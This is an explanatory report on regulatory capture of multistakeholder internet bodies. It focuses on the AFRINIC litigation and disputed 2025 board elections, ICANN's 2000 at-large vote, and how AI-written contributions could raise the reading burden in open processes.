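# Capture of multistakeholder internet bodies and the effect of AI-assisted participation

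## What is a multistakeholder body, and what counts as capturing one?

A multistakeholder body is an institution in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil society take part in decisions, and governments alone do not have the final say. The best-known examples run parts of the internet. They keep domain names unique, hand out the numeric addresses computers use to find each other, and write the technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. Most of them hold meetings and run mailing lists that anyone may join.

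That openness lets a company, a state or a rich individual send more people, for longer, than anyone else can, which may let it steer the body's decisions toward its own interests. Scholars of regulation call this capture. The work involved used to limit it somewhat, because a person had to learn the subject and write something that engineers would take seriously, and few people would do that a hundred times. Language models now write proposals, comments and emails in seconds, at almost no cost. Whether this makes capture easier depends on how each body makes decisions and on what "capture" means.

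### Who decides in each body

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, coordinates the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as example.org into internet addresses. Anyone may comment on its proposals, but a board makes the binding decisions. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee picks eight of them, and the committee's eighteen voting delegates come from registries, registrars, businesses, user groups, the technical community and governments. The groups for generic domains such as .com, for country domains such as .uk and for internet addresses nominate two directors each. The organisation for individual users nominates one, and ICANN's president holds the remaining seat. A committee of governments advises the board,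 but no government official may be a director.

Five of ICANN's constituent groups, including the governments' committee, also form the Empowered Community under the bylaws. It can remove directors and reject budgets, and the board cannot change the most basic bylaws without its consent. It used this last power in July 2026, when it approved the board's May proposal to amend two articles (ICANN Empowered Community, *Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2026).

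The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that carry data across the internet, has no members. People participate by signing up to a mailing list, and the IETF expects them all to do so as individuals, "including those paid to participate". Working groups draft the standards, and each chair judges when the group has agreed. Area Directors, the engineers who oversee each technical field, appoint the chairs, according to *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*. The guide comes from the IETF's AIPREF Working Group, which works on how publishers can state preferences about AI's use of their content.

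The chair looks for rough consensus, which means that the group must answer objections but nobody counts votes. The engineer Pete Resnick (2014) explains the rule with a deliberately extreme example in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. A few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network, and nobody replies. The chair then issues a last call, the final period for objections, and a hundred people write in to say that the document is ready. There is still no consensus, because nobody has answered the objection. Once a group has considered an objection and explained why it is overruling it, the work can go ahead even if the objector still disagrees. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, partly so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote. Resnick wrote down these principles because he saw practice drifting away from them, with more and more decisions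 that looked just like votes.

Five Regional Internet Registries (RIRs) allocate internet addresses: AFRINIC in Africa, APNIC in the Asia-Pacific region, ARIN in North America, LACNIC in Latin America and the Caribbean, and RIPE NCC in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Anyone may argue about address policy at a registry's meetings and on its mailing lists, where a proposal needs consensus. But only resource members, the organisations that hold addresses from the registry, can vote in its board elections. RIPE NCC gives each member one vote, while APNIC gives more votes to members with larger holdings.

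The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages, including CSS, the language for layout, and guidelines for making sites usable by disabled people. Member organisations pay dues, and their employees draft standards in working groups with invited experts. The groups aim for consensus, and outsiders can comment on the drafts. Before the W3C recommends a finished draft, one representative from each member organisation reviews it.

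The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners talk but make no decisions. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations and described it as a platform for discussion. It also cited more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that follow the same model. A well-resourced actor could shape the agenda or mood of such a meeting, but could not use it to make binding rules.

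The label "multistakeholder" covers a corporation with a board, a group of individuals with no formal membership, five membership associations, a consortium of dues-paying organisations and an annual conference. The founders of the older bodies did not use the label. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, said in a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) that people founding ICANN and the registries never spoke of "multistakeholder" but often of "privatization", and that the IETF treated individuals as representing only themselves. The word came from United Nations summits of the 1990s. Internet institutions adopted it between 2002 and 2005, when many states were attacking ICANN's right to make policy and its defenders needed a vocabulary that governments would accept.

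Mueller thinks the word "multistakeholder" has done harm, because any organisation can qualify for it by inviting a lot of people. He thinks the important question is who decides and how. This is useful even if one rejects his larger view that these bodies should openly call themselves alternatives to state power. Someone who wants to capture a body has to control whatever produces its decisions, and that is hard to identify from a long list of attendees.

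### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of American regulators. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. One of his cases was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the roads. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one railway station, but 7,000 for one that served two or more and so competed with the trains. The term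 "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the article became the standard reference for the idea.

The truck study is suggestive. Stigler's general method is shakier, because he held that one should infer the purpose of a policy from its effects: find out who gained, and conclude that the policy existed for their sake. Every policy makes somebody better off, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take up this objection, which they credit to the economist Roger Noll, and propose a stricter standard. In their definition, regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture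 should therefore show three things:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to refute it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the special interest.
3. Intent and action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common at present. They also use "industry" as shorthand, since a trade union or an activist group could also be responsible for capture. Applied to internet bodies, capture means that one interest, through its own actions, repeatedly bends a body's decisions away from the public interest and toward itself.

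The public interest is hard to define for these bodies. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. Internet bodies have no legislature above them, so the nearest substitute is their own bylaws and charters. ICANN's bylaws commit it to act for the benefit of the internet community as a whole, and list "avoiding capture" among its core values. An IETF working group has a charter that defines its task. These documents are a weaker test than a statute, because an actor who dominates the drafting of a charter also sets the standard for judging the result.

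Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off abolishing the arrangement or replacing it entirely. Abolishing an address registry is hardly an option, because somebody has to make sure that two networks do not use the same address, so strong capture of a registry would have to mean that the community needs a different one.

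### Ten engineers

If a firm pays ten engineers to write an IETF standard, that alone is not a problem. Somebody has to do the work, and the IETF knows that employers pay many of the people who do it. The firm presumably expects to profit, but under the Carpenter and Moss test, neither profit nor the number of engineers is evidence of capture.

Four further facts would together change the verdict. First, the standard would have to serve the public worse than some available alternative, by a measure that critics can state. For example, the charter might call for a protocol that runs well on any equipment, while the draft runs well only on the firm's chips. Second, the firm's people would have to have changed the decision. Evidence of this could be that the group favoured another design until the ten arrived, or that outsiders pointed out the problem with the chips and the draft went forward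 without an answer. Third, the firm would have to have wanted this outcome and worked for it, for example by telling its staff to block the rival design or to conceal who employs them. Fourth, there would have to be a pattern, because a single bad standard may be a mistake or the result of an argument that the better side happened to lose.

Without the intent, the case is one of ordinary influence. Ten engineers who sincerely share their employer's preferences in protocols, and who say openly where they work, may well tilt the result. Other participants can dislike this and try to balance it, but it happens in any open process when one side does more of the work. If nobody else would have written the standard, even a tilted one may leave the public better off, and a critic could allege weak capture at most.

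Intent will usually be the hardest part to prove because outsiders seldom see a company's instructions to its staff. A careful accuser will often be able to show influence and a suspicious outcome, but not intent.

### Four routes

A well-resourced actor is a company, state or wealthy individual that can spend far more on a process than its typical participant. Such an actor can try to capture a body by winning votes, supplying the labour, using money or lawsuits, or wearing out the other participants. The body's decision rule strongly affects which of these methods is worth trying.

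Votes matter most at the registries. RIPE NCC had 19,713 eligible members at its general meeting in May 2025, and 1,039 of them (5.3%) voted. At that turnout, 520 votes, from under 3% of eligible members, would have decided a yes-or-no question. The turnout figures appear in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, an opinion piece by Lu Heng, the chief executive of LARUS, a company in the internet address business. Lu argues that registries should have much less discretion over addresses, and LARUS has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but this does not affect the arithmetic. At the IETF, by contrast, greater numbers should give a side no advantage, so long as the chair follows the rule.

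One way to capture almost any multistakeholder body is to supply its labour. Whoever writes and edits the drafts, chairs the calls and turns up every week has a large say in which options the group considers. Few people can compete with someone who does all this. One recent ICANN meeting had 2,195 attendees, by Lu's count, but an average of only 47 people in the room at each session. Capturing a body this way breaks no rule, and from the outside it looks the same as public service.

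Money and lawsuits put pressure on the organisation itself. These bodies depend on fees, dues or sponsors, and those that are corporations can be sued in ordinary courts, where a rich opponent can keep a small nonprofit in litigation for years, as happened to AFRINIC. The stakes have grown because the older IPv4 addresses have run short, and companies now lease, trade and litigate over the ones they hold.

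The remaining route to capture is exhausting the opposition. Resnick describes a minority that still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed but has no energy left to fight it, and says "Forget it, do what you want". He regards this as capitulation, which leaves the objection unresolved. A chair can easily mistake the minority's silence for agreement. An actor with salaried staff can keep a dispute going for longer than volunteers can bear, and so prevail without winning any arguments.

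### Participation cost and reading cost

All four routes have costs, and two kinds of cost recur in the argument about AI. Participation cost is the time, money and skill a person needs to make a contribution that others will take seriously. Stigler argued that it would be absurdly expensive for citizens in a democracy to vote on every issue that concerned some of them, so they leave most decisions to representatives, which gives organised industries a chance to influence those decisions. Mueller makes a similar point about internet bodies, where many people lack the time, resources or knowledge to follow each controversy. A high participation cost keeps out newcomers and small organisations, but also anyone who wants to pose as many separate participants.

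Other people must spend time reading and judging each contribution, and open bodies accept this deliberately. ICANN has to explain how comments influenced its policies, and an IETF group has to answer objections no matter who raises them. These obligations give outsiders a real voice, but they also let outsiders use up the time of the people who must respond.

In another of Resnick's cases, an engineer who has lost a technical argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, some of them from sales and marketing. Each posts a short message in favour of the engineer's design. The chair replies to each of them, explains why the group chose otherwise, and asks whether they have any new information. Nobody answers, and the chair may then declare rough consensus against the hundred. Posting a message took the recruits little effort, but giving a technical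 reason would have been hard, and their silence showed that they had none. Recruits with language models could each send back a plausible reason within a minute, and the chair would then have a hundred replies to read.

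## What happened at AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry?

AFRINIC is a company in Mauritius with a little over 2,000 resource members. A dispute with one of them, Cloud Innovation, temporarily cut off AFRINIC's access to its bank accounts and later contributed to the loss of its board. Cloud Innovation is a Seychelles company controlled by Lu Heng, who also runs the address business LARUS.

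### Four blocks of addresses

AFRINIC gave Cloud Innovation its first block of IPv4 addresses in July 2013 and three more over the next three years, 6,291,456 addresses in all. Emmanuel Vitus, a consultant and persistent critic of the company, gives this history in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. Registries allocate addresses according to need and charge only administrative fees. At the time, the other registries were running out, so IPv4 addresses had a market price, and AFRINIC had the last sizeable pool still available on those terms. Anyone who could obtain addresses in Africa and lease them elsewhere could make a lot of money.

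AFRINIC says Cloud Innovation broke its Registration Service Agreement with the registry. ARIN (2021), the North American registry, sided with AFRINIC early. Its chief executive wrote that Cloud Innovation had itself indicated that it mostly leased out the addresses, and that AFRINIC appeared to be within its rights to reclaim them, though a Mauritian court would have to consider the matter. *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* (CircleID, November 2026) reports measurements linking Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses found in use outside the continent.

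Cloud Innovation and LARUS reply that AFRINIC enforced its rules selectively, and that nobody can keep track of where every customer uses an address. For *AfriNIC*, a student research report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts. One said that people inside AFRINIC had been allocating addresses improperly, and profiting from it, well before this dispute, which makes the complaint about selective enforcement easier to believe. It does not show that Cloud Innovation got its blocks improperly, or that it was free to lease them abroad.

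### Thirty-two lawsuits

*Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* (Kayihura, 2022), written by AFRINIC's then chief executive, traces the litigation to a letter of 10 March 2021 in which AFRINIC told Cloud Innovation that it was in breach. Two weeks later the company applied for an injunction and got one. A judge found for AFRINIC on 7 July, and AFRINIC moved to end the company's membership. Cloud Innovation appealed, and on 15 July AFRINIC promised to respect the injunction until the appeal was over. The court dismissed the appeal in February 2022, but Cloud Innovation also won an injunction on a separate application it had filed in December 2021.

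Meanwhile, on 23 July 2021, Cloud Innovation applied for a provisional order freezing AFRINIC's accounts at two banks, and the court granted it. The accounts stayed frozen for about twelve weeks, until the court declared the order void on 15 October. Cloud Innovation then applied to freeze up to $10 million, leaving AFRINIC $100,000 a month for vital expenses, but failed. In September it had also tried to attach the 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet given out, in an application that lasted four days. Two further claims, for $1.8 billion in compensation and $80 million for defamation, were still open when AFRINIC last updated its list of cases.

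That list, AFRINIC's *Court Cases*, has 59 entries from June 2020 to October 2023. Cloud Innovation brought 32 of them, and a LARUS company brought five more. Almost all of Cloud Innovation's finished cases were withdrawn or dismissed. But an interim order takes effect before the case is decided, so a company that wanted to keep its addresses did not need to control AFRINIC, as long as AFRINIC could not act. This is a little different from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since the registry was kept from carrying out its decisions, and nobody distorted the decisions themselves.

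Whether Cloud Innovation sued in bad faith is less clear. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the Supreme Court of Mauritius examined whether at least nine of its injunction applications were an abuse of process. In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius*, Lu (2022) told members of the European registry that the judge had found his company not vexatious and entitled to seek injunctions. A firm has reason to go to court when somebody tries to take away its main asset, so the number of cases does not prove bad faith.

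### No board, then a receiver

AFRINIC is an ordinary company under Mauritian law, without the immunity that international organisations have, so any member with a grievance could sue it in the local courts. Directors' terms ran out while litigation held up elections, and from 2022 the board had too few directors for a quorum. The chief executive's contract also expired with no plan for a successor, which one expert interviewed by Barhoumi and colleagues considered AFRINIC's own failure. The post stayed empty for nearly three years.

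In March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the Supreme Court to appoint a receiver, an outsider whom a court puts in charge of a troubled company. The court appointed one on 12 September 2023, and the receiver's job included organising an election for a new board. According to a communiqué that AFRINIC issued jointly with its receiver (AFRINIC, 2025), directors whose terms had expired kept managing the company until an appeal against the court's decision failed in October 2024. The current receiver, the accountant Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025.

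Cloud Innovation can fairly say that it asked for the one thing that might produce a board. Its opponents thought a litigant was helping to choose the terms of AFRINIC's return to normal. Meanwhile, AFRINIC had not done its main job, issuing new addresses, since November 2024, according to a government notice from July 2025.

### The election of June 2025

All eight elected seats were open at once. Dabee put a senior English barrister, Simon Davenport, in charge of the nominations committee, and Davenport picked the other members after advertising for them. None came from AFRINIC's region. Dabee said this was because every regional seat was up for election and he could not favour any region.

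Then in late April members discovered that Mauritius's company register listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC under company law, which is different from being a resource member. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) explains that company-law membership would in effect have given Cloud Innovation a place in the registry's governing body. Critics also objected that two members of the nominations committee had earlier written an opinion supporting the registration. Dabee blamed the registrar of companies for the entry and said he had had it removed.

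ICANN, which recognised AFRINIC as a registry in 2005, publicly raised doubts about the election on 6 June. On 18 June it went to court, asking for a public statement on Cloud Innovation's status and for a new nominations committee. The judge ruled the next day that ICANN had no standing. She accepted Dabee's offer to publish the statement but refused to replace the committee, saying that insisting on its removal would work against getting a board elected. ICANN's general counsel described the outcome as a victory.

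AFRINIC's members could register a representative to vote online, which required a notarised statement of authority, or send someone to vote in person on 23 June. Under the bylaws, one member could act as proxy for up to five others at the meeting. But the election rules also accepted powers of attorney, documents that here authorised one person to vote for another, and set no limit on how many a person could bring. This made the limit on proxies ineffective, because a power of attorney serves the same purpose in an election.

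ISPA (2025), the association of South African internet service providers, reported that people then arrived with more than 800 purported powers of attorney, in a registry with fewer than 2,400 members. One member's authorised representative came to vote and learned that someone else had already voted for that member, with a power of attorney it had never given. Another member found that staff had recorded a power of attorney in its name, but the document had disappeared from the record by the time it asked for a copy. ISPA received similar reports from organisations elsewhere in Africa.

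Eight hundred votes would be a third of the membership. ISPA's later *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) reports that a single party, which it does not name, claimed nearly half. Either share could have decided the election. If AFRINIC's other members had voted at the same rate as RIPE NCC's members did in May 2025, about 5%, they would have cast fewer than 130 votes.

The nominations committee suspended the vote at 17:32 that day. The suspension ended hours later without notice, and counting continued. ISPA's lawyer opened a criminal case with the Mauritian police the same evening. Two days later, with ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government objecting, Dabee annulled the election. Moyo (2025), in *AFRINIC slammed for controversial board election*, quotes him as saying he did so to protect the legitimacy of the organisation and would ask the court for time to hold "new, fully-verified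 elections".

### One forged document, or more?

ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, had written to Dabee on the day of the annulment. In ICANN's *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election* (2025), he contrasted the five-proxy limit with the lack of any limit on powers of attorney and threatened a formal review of whether AFRINIC still met the criteria for a registry. He also raised the conduct of the Number Resource Society (NRS), a campaign group that wants companies to own their addresses outright. Its representatives had reportedly emailed voters a list of candidates it endorsed, in a way that suggested access to the voter roll, and ICANN had seen a copy with AFRINIC's logo. ICANN asked whether Dabee knew of anyone, including NRS, obtaining powers of attorney by fraud, but did not claim to know whether anyone had.

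Dabee replied that he had found one forged power of attorney. ICANN wrote again on 3 July to say that several members had reported invalid documents. Lindqvist also noted that a news platform kept repeating that there had been only one. ICANN understood from the platform's editor-in-chief that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funded it. The platform is BTW Media, also called Blue Tech Wave. In CircleID's *The Misinformation War Over Africa's Internet Registry*, Vitus points out that BTW Media's own pages list LARUS as its owner, and he counts 406 posts in its AFRINIC category. Its coverage of the dispute is best read as representing one party's side.

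That party has a real argument. BTW Media's *A radical proposal, or a necessary reset?* claims that one doubtful proxy cancelled an election in which hundreds of others went unquestioned. BTW Media's *The election plan written under court supervision* makes the argument more carefully. The June rules did not specify how to handle conflicting documents for the same member, or how serious a defect had to be before it voided the vote. Dabee never published how many powers of attorney were in dispute, or whether they could have changed the result for even one seat. The annulment also threw out the votes of members who had done everything correctly.

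Much of this is right, and ICANN (2025) complained about the same silence in an open letter of 16 July. It asked for a full report of the investigation and noted that Dabee had said he could not report on the extent of the irregularities. But "only one forgery" is a weak defence when nobody has published a check of the other documents. The members who complained were the ones who happened to turn up or ask. Annulment looks like the right decision because up to half of the possible votes arrived on unverified paper, but Dabee's failure to explain it properly gave Cloud Innovation its best argument.

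The second complaint is that ICANN overreached. The court found that ICANN had no right to bring its case, and the Internet Governance Project, which is scathing about Lu's lawsuits, called the intervention "a lamentable over-reach". BTW Media's *Who controls the internet in Africa?* goes further, arguing that ICANN wants to centralise power over the registries through new rules that would let it withdraw recognition from them. ICANN was high-handed in giving Dabee about a day to answer fourteen questions. But it had no power to run the election, and its July letter suggested an independent election expert, public declarations of interest and online voting for the rerun, which it said were not directives.

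### The rerun in September

The Supreme Court gave Dabee until 30 September 2025 to try again. But in July, Cloud Innovation asked the same court to wind AFRINIC up. It had its own choice of liquidator in mind, according to AFRINIC (2025), and argued that only liquidation could protect the networks that depended on the registry. ICANN called the move one member's latest attempt to gain control of AFRINIC for its own commercial interests.

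A week later the prime minister of Mauritius made AFRINIC a "declared company", which opened an official investigation into its affairs. ISPA understood the status to protect AFRINIC from liquidation while an inspector investigated. In the notice, reproduced in Schiefner's *AfriNIC* (2025), the prime minister called the process that had led to the receivership "legally questionable" and complained that two successive receivers had failed to put a board in place.

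The new election had no powers of attorney and no proxies. Voting took place entirely online, and every member had to name one person to vote for it, even if it had registered for June. ISPA set out how the checks would work:

1. The member submitted a single form naming its voter.
2. AFRINIC told all of that member's registered contacts, any of whom could object.
3. AFRINIC tried to confirm that the voter really represented the member.
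4. It published the full list of voters, so that members could see who was going to vote for them.

The second and fourth steps would have exposed the problem that the South African association reported in June, because a member would have learned before the vote that a stranger was claiming to represent it. Voters also had to use an email address at the member's own domain and pass identity and biometric checks. Even BTW Media accepted that these changes made votes much easier to trace.

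A case that Cloud Innovation had brought against Dabee led to another safeguard. On 5 September a judge ordered that the election go ahead under the supervision of Mauritius's Electoral Commissioner, who runs the country's public elections (AFRINIC, *Important Communiqué dated 06 September 2025*, 2025). Members voted from 10 to 12 September, and AFRINIC announced eight new directors on the 15th. The NRO (2025), the joint body of the five registries, welcomed the result in a letter to the prime minister.

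BTW Media's *Why AFRINIC's electoral integrity is a test of Mauritius' constitutional strength* has since argued that the September vote openly broke AFRINIC's constitution. The argument has some merit, because if the bylaws allow five proxies, an election that allows none departs from them, as did an election that accepted unlimited powers of attorney. But the September ban on proxies at least applied equally to every member and made it harder to vote in someone else's name. The outlet's complaint that AFRINIC published neither an observer's report nor vote totals for each candidate is more troubling, since publishing both would have taken little effort.

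### The Number Resource Society and the courts

The old lawsuits were still running when the new directors took office, and new ones followed. On 8 October 2025 Dabee applied to end the receivership. AFRINIC's board told members in March 2026 that Cloud Innovation had objected and had also asked the Supreme Court to invalidate the directors' appointment. The board said the company was also trying to stop AFRINIC from issuing addresses and had objected to a committee that was to review the bylaws.

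NRS kept writing to members. In December 2025 it alleged irregularities in the September election and asked recipients whether they had registered and voted. AFRINIC replied that NRS was not a member, that nobody had authorised it to check anything, and that its messages were spam. In 2026 NRS offered members the "NRS Shield", which it presented as protection for their addresses. Members who joined would sign a power of attorney letting NRS represent them in disputes with the registry. Vitus's *Registry Under Siege*, published in CircleID, describes the emails. A broad power of attorney could give its holder more power than a vote, because AFRINIC's bylaws let members make other decisions about the company, as ICANN had warned the previous summer.

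NRS's independence from Lu is in question. The Internet Governance Project describes it as his advocacy group and accuses it of a campaign "to sway, and sometimes buy, votes" in registry elections, though its post gives no details of any purchase. Vitus, drawing on reporting by The Register, a technology news site, notes that in 2021 the NRS website listed the same Hong Kong address as LARUS. NRS said another trace of LARUS on its site came from a website template the company had supplied. NRS describes itself as a nonprofit membership organisation that campaigns for businesses to own their internet addresses. People can hold this position honestly, but ownership would also remove the basis on which AFRINIC tried to reclaim Cloud Innovation's addresses.

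### Late 2026

AFRINIC has resumed issuing addresses and is working again in most of the ways that matter to network operators. In February 2026 its board ratified a transfer policy that bars IPv4 addresses from its pool from leaving the region, and another company promptly sued. In July its policy mailing list received a flood of messages. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports that members met there in November to discuss policy, with ISPA as host.

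The legal position is much less settled. On 9 October 2026 Cloud Innovation reappeared in the company register as a member of AFRINIC, the status that had caused the dispute before the June election. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) sets out both sides. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, which it says required its name to be added to the register. AFRINIC had earlier cited the same order as evidence that the name would be removed. It now also relies on the oral ruling of 19 June 2025, in which the judge described Cloud Innovation as "simply a resource member". On 29 October Dabee, still the receiver, demanded that the registrar remove the entry.

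The petition to wind up AFRINIC is also still pending. In May 2026 the court allowed ICANN to join the case as a party, this time with standing. Vitus, citing an unnamed judge and other sources, reports that the court has reinstated the petition after Cloud Innovation's lawyer was absent and will take it up in February 2027. He found no published order setting that date.

### Four and a half years

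Court orders and a changed voting rule restored AFRINIC's board. The Supreme Court appointed someone to run the company when its directors no longer could, and set a deadline for an election. After the first election collapsed, the court extended the deadline and sent a public official to observe the second. The new rule allowed each member one confirmed voter, so there was no longer any advantage in collecting signatures. Both remedies were slow, and the courts had also been a source of trouble. In 2021 a judge froze AFRINIC's accounts, and it took twelve weeks to reverse the freeze.

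AFRINIC sent its breach letter in March 2021 and had an elected board in September 2025. It had no working board for about three of those years, and it says the litigation has cost it millions of dollars. Cloud Innovation still holds its addresses, and Dabee, who asked in October 2025 to be released, was still serving legal notices a year later.

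## What did open elections at ICANN and APNIC show?

AFRINIC's members were organisations the registry already knew. ICANN held a far more open election in 2000, inviting anyone in the world with an email address and a postal address to help choose its board for free. Companies and government bodies then recruited many voters, and ICANN abandoned direct elections in 2002. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, had a smaller scare over capture in 2023 and kept its elections.

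### Anyone with an email address

The original plan for ICANN gave nine board seats to technical and business groups and nine to ordinary internet users, known as the At-Large membership. Nobody had settled how the users would fill their seats. In late 1999 the board favoured an indirect system, in which members would elect a council that would pick the directors. Campaigners objected, and in March 2000 the board agreed to direct elections for five of the nine seats, one for each region of the world.

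To join, an applicant gave a name, an email address and a postal address on ICANN's website. ICANN then emailed a member number and password and sent a PIN by post. The applicant had to enter all three on the website to activate the membership. Activated members could rank the candidates online between 1 and 10 October.

The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* recalls an early fear that companies or single-issue groups might capture the election by mobilising enough voters to win every seat. Its author both observed the election and sat on the committee that designed the rules. Some people thought five regional contests would make this harder than one worldwide ballot. The committee did not find that argument compelling, and it chose regions mainly because the bylaws required geographic balance. Although regional contests do make it harder to win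 every seat, they make it much easier to win one. In Africa 130 people voted, so an organisation with 150 willing voters there could have outvoted everybody else.

### 158,593 applications

ICANN had set a minimum of 5,000 members and expected at most about 20,000. ICANN (2000) published applications and votes by region, and its *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the number of people who finished the process in time.

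| Region | Applications | Activated members | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 |

These figures leave out people who tried to register and failed. ICANN had designed its servers for about 100 applications a day, and they broke down repeatedly in July. IT World Canada's *ICANN closes at-large membership registration* reported that staff could not handle more than 200 applications an hour and that the website was limiting access, which board member Vint Cerf confirmed. Some people in Asia suspected that ICANN was deliberately turning them away.

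### Japan, then China

The most detailed account of what happened next is *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study. The study's ten research teams had a stake in the subject, since they wanted more elections and their members included three losing candidates, but they were frank about the abuses.

The surge began in Japan. Jun Murai was the only Japanese director on ICANN's board, and people in Japan feared losing his seat. In May 2000, ICANN released figures that showed few Japanese registrations. The Japan ICANN Forum, which the country's domain registry proposed and the telecommunications ministry backed, opened a Japanese website explaining how to join. Many of its member companies emailed employees encouraging them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. Yahoo! Japan put a link on its front page. Japan had 338 members on 22 May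 and 38,931 by the end of July.

China's membership rose late and quickly, from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later. According to the study, China's domain registry was probably behind the campaign to sign up members, which included a prize draw for a free computer. Taiwan's membership rose from 71 to more than 9,000 in the same month.

Japan's candidate, Masanobu Katoh, had the support of the government and several large companies. He won 13,913 of the region's 17,745 votes, or 78%. The two Chinese candidates together got 2,499, although China had 33,670 registered members. Many Chinese applicants never activated their memberships. They had applied close to the deadline, the post was slow, and ICANN had addressed its letters in the Latin alphabet. Some had probably joined for patriotic reasons or for the prize draw and then lost interest. The posted PIN was the election's main check on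 identity. It worked partly because the inconvenience screened out people with little interest, but it also excluded genuine voters whose letters got lost.

The Japanese drive also made it harder for others to stand. A candidate whom ICANN's nominating committee had not picked needed endorsements from 2% of the region's activated members, so as Japanese membership grew, candidates from smaller countries needed more endorsements. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan got 765 and needed 768. The study could not explain this threshold, since 2% of 38,246 is 765. ICANN probably used a slightly higher membership count. The regional total it published with the results was 38,397, and 2% of that is 768. The thresholds for the other regions also fit the later totals.

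Japanese civil society groups publicly objected to the mobilisation, calling it nationalistic and top-down. Their own candidate, Yukika Matsumoto, did not reach the ballot. Members of the Japan ICANN Forum replied that they had read the election rules beforehand and found nothing against what they did. According to the study, Japanese employers and trade unions had until recently told people how to vote in ordinary elections, and few in Japan considered this unfair.

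### What the organisers could and could not win

Elsewhere the drives looked more like ordinary politics. Germany had 20,475 of Europe's 35,942 applicants, thanks largely to an active community of internet users and a press campaign led by the online edition of *Der Spiegel*. Andy Müller-Maguhn, spokesman for the German hackers' group Chaos Computer Club, won with 52%. Brazil had 80% of Latin America's members, and a Brazilian won there. In North America the study found no evidence of a concerted attempt by companies to use their large workforces to take the seat, although many people had expected one. The winner was Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had called for ICANN's president and general counsel to resign.

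These results are poor evidence that ICANN's decisions would have been captured. Elected directors held only five of the board's nineteen seats, and one contested seat does not amount to the repeated bending of decisions that Carpenter and Moss require. Nor did anyone show that Katoh voted against the public interest. The Asian contest does show that when joining is free and few people are paying attention, an employer or a ministry can assemble a majority within weeks. It also shows how hard it is to say when this becomes improper, since one person's effort at capture is, in the study's words, another's "get-out-the-vote drive". The clearest difference is between a newspaper that tells its readers about an election and an employer that tells its staff whom to choose, because employees may reasonably wonder whether anyone will check how they voted.

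Fraud was a separate and more serious worry, because nobody could measure it. The Carter Center's observer considered the five results acceptable, but thought it would not have been hard for people to register several times. He wrote that somebody in Asia had apparently registered people in batches, which would have let organisers vote on their behalf if they obtained the PINs. Much of his information was second-hand. A Japanese campaign group had told him about companies and government agencies soliciting votes, and he could not test the voter list himself. In his view, the system relied on good faith, and perhaps on the stakes being too low for anyone to bother stealing the election.

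### ICANN drops the vote

ICANN had never promised a second election. The bylaw changes that set up the 2000 vote expired automatically once it was over, and ICANN commissioned a study of what to do next. In November 2001, ICANN's committee recommended that users continue to help choose the board, but with a narrower electorate limited to people who could be identified. In February 2002, ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, published a report to the board that proposed ending the elections.

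The board agreed with him in Accra on 14 March. Its resolution cited doubts about a worldwide online vote among self-selected, "largely unverifiable" voters who would be easy to capture. The directors also said they were not persuaded that elections were the only or best way to represent the public, and called for another way for users to take part. Later that year ICANN removed elections from its bylaws and set up an advisory committee for users instead. Users now nominate one director, although the original plan gave them half the seats.

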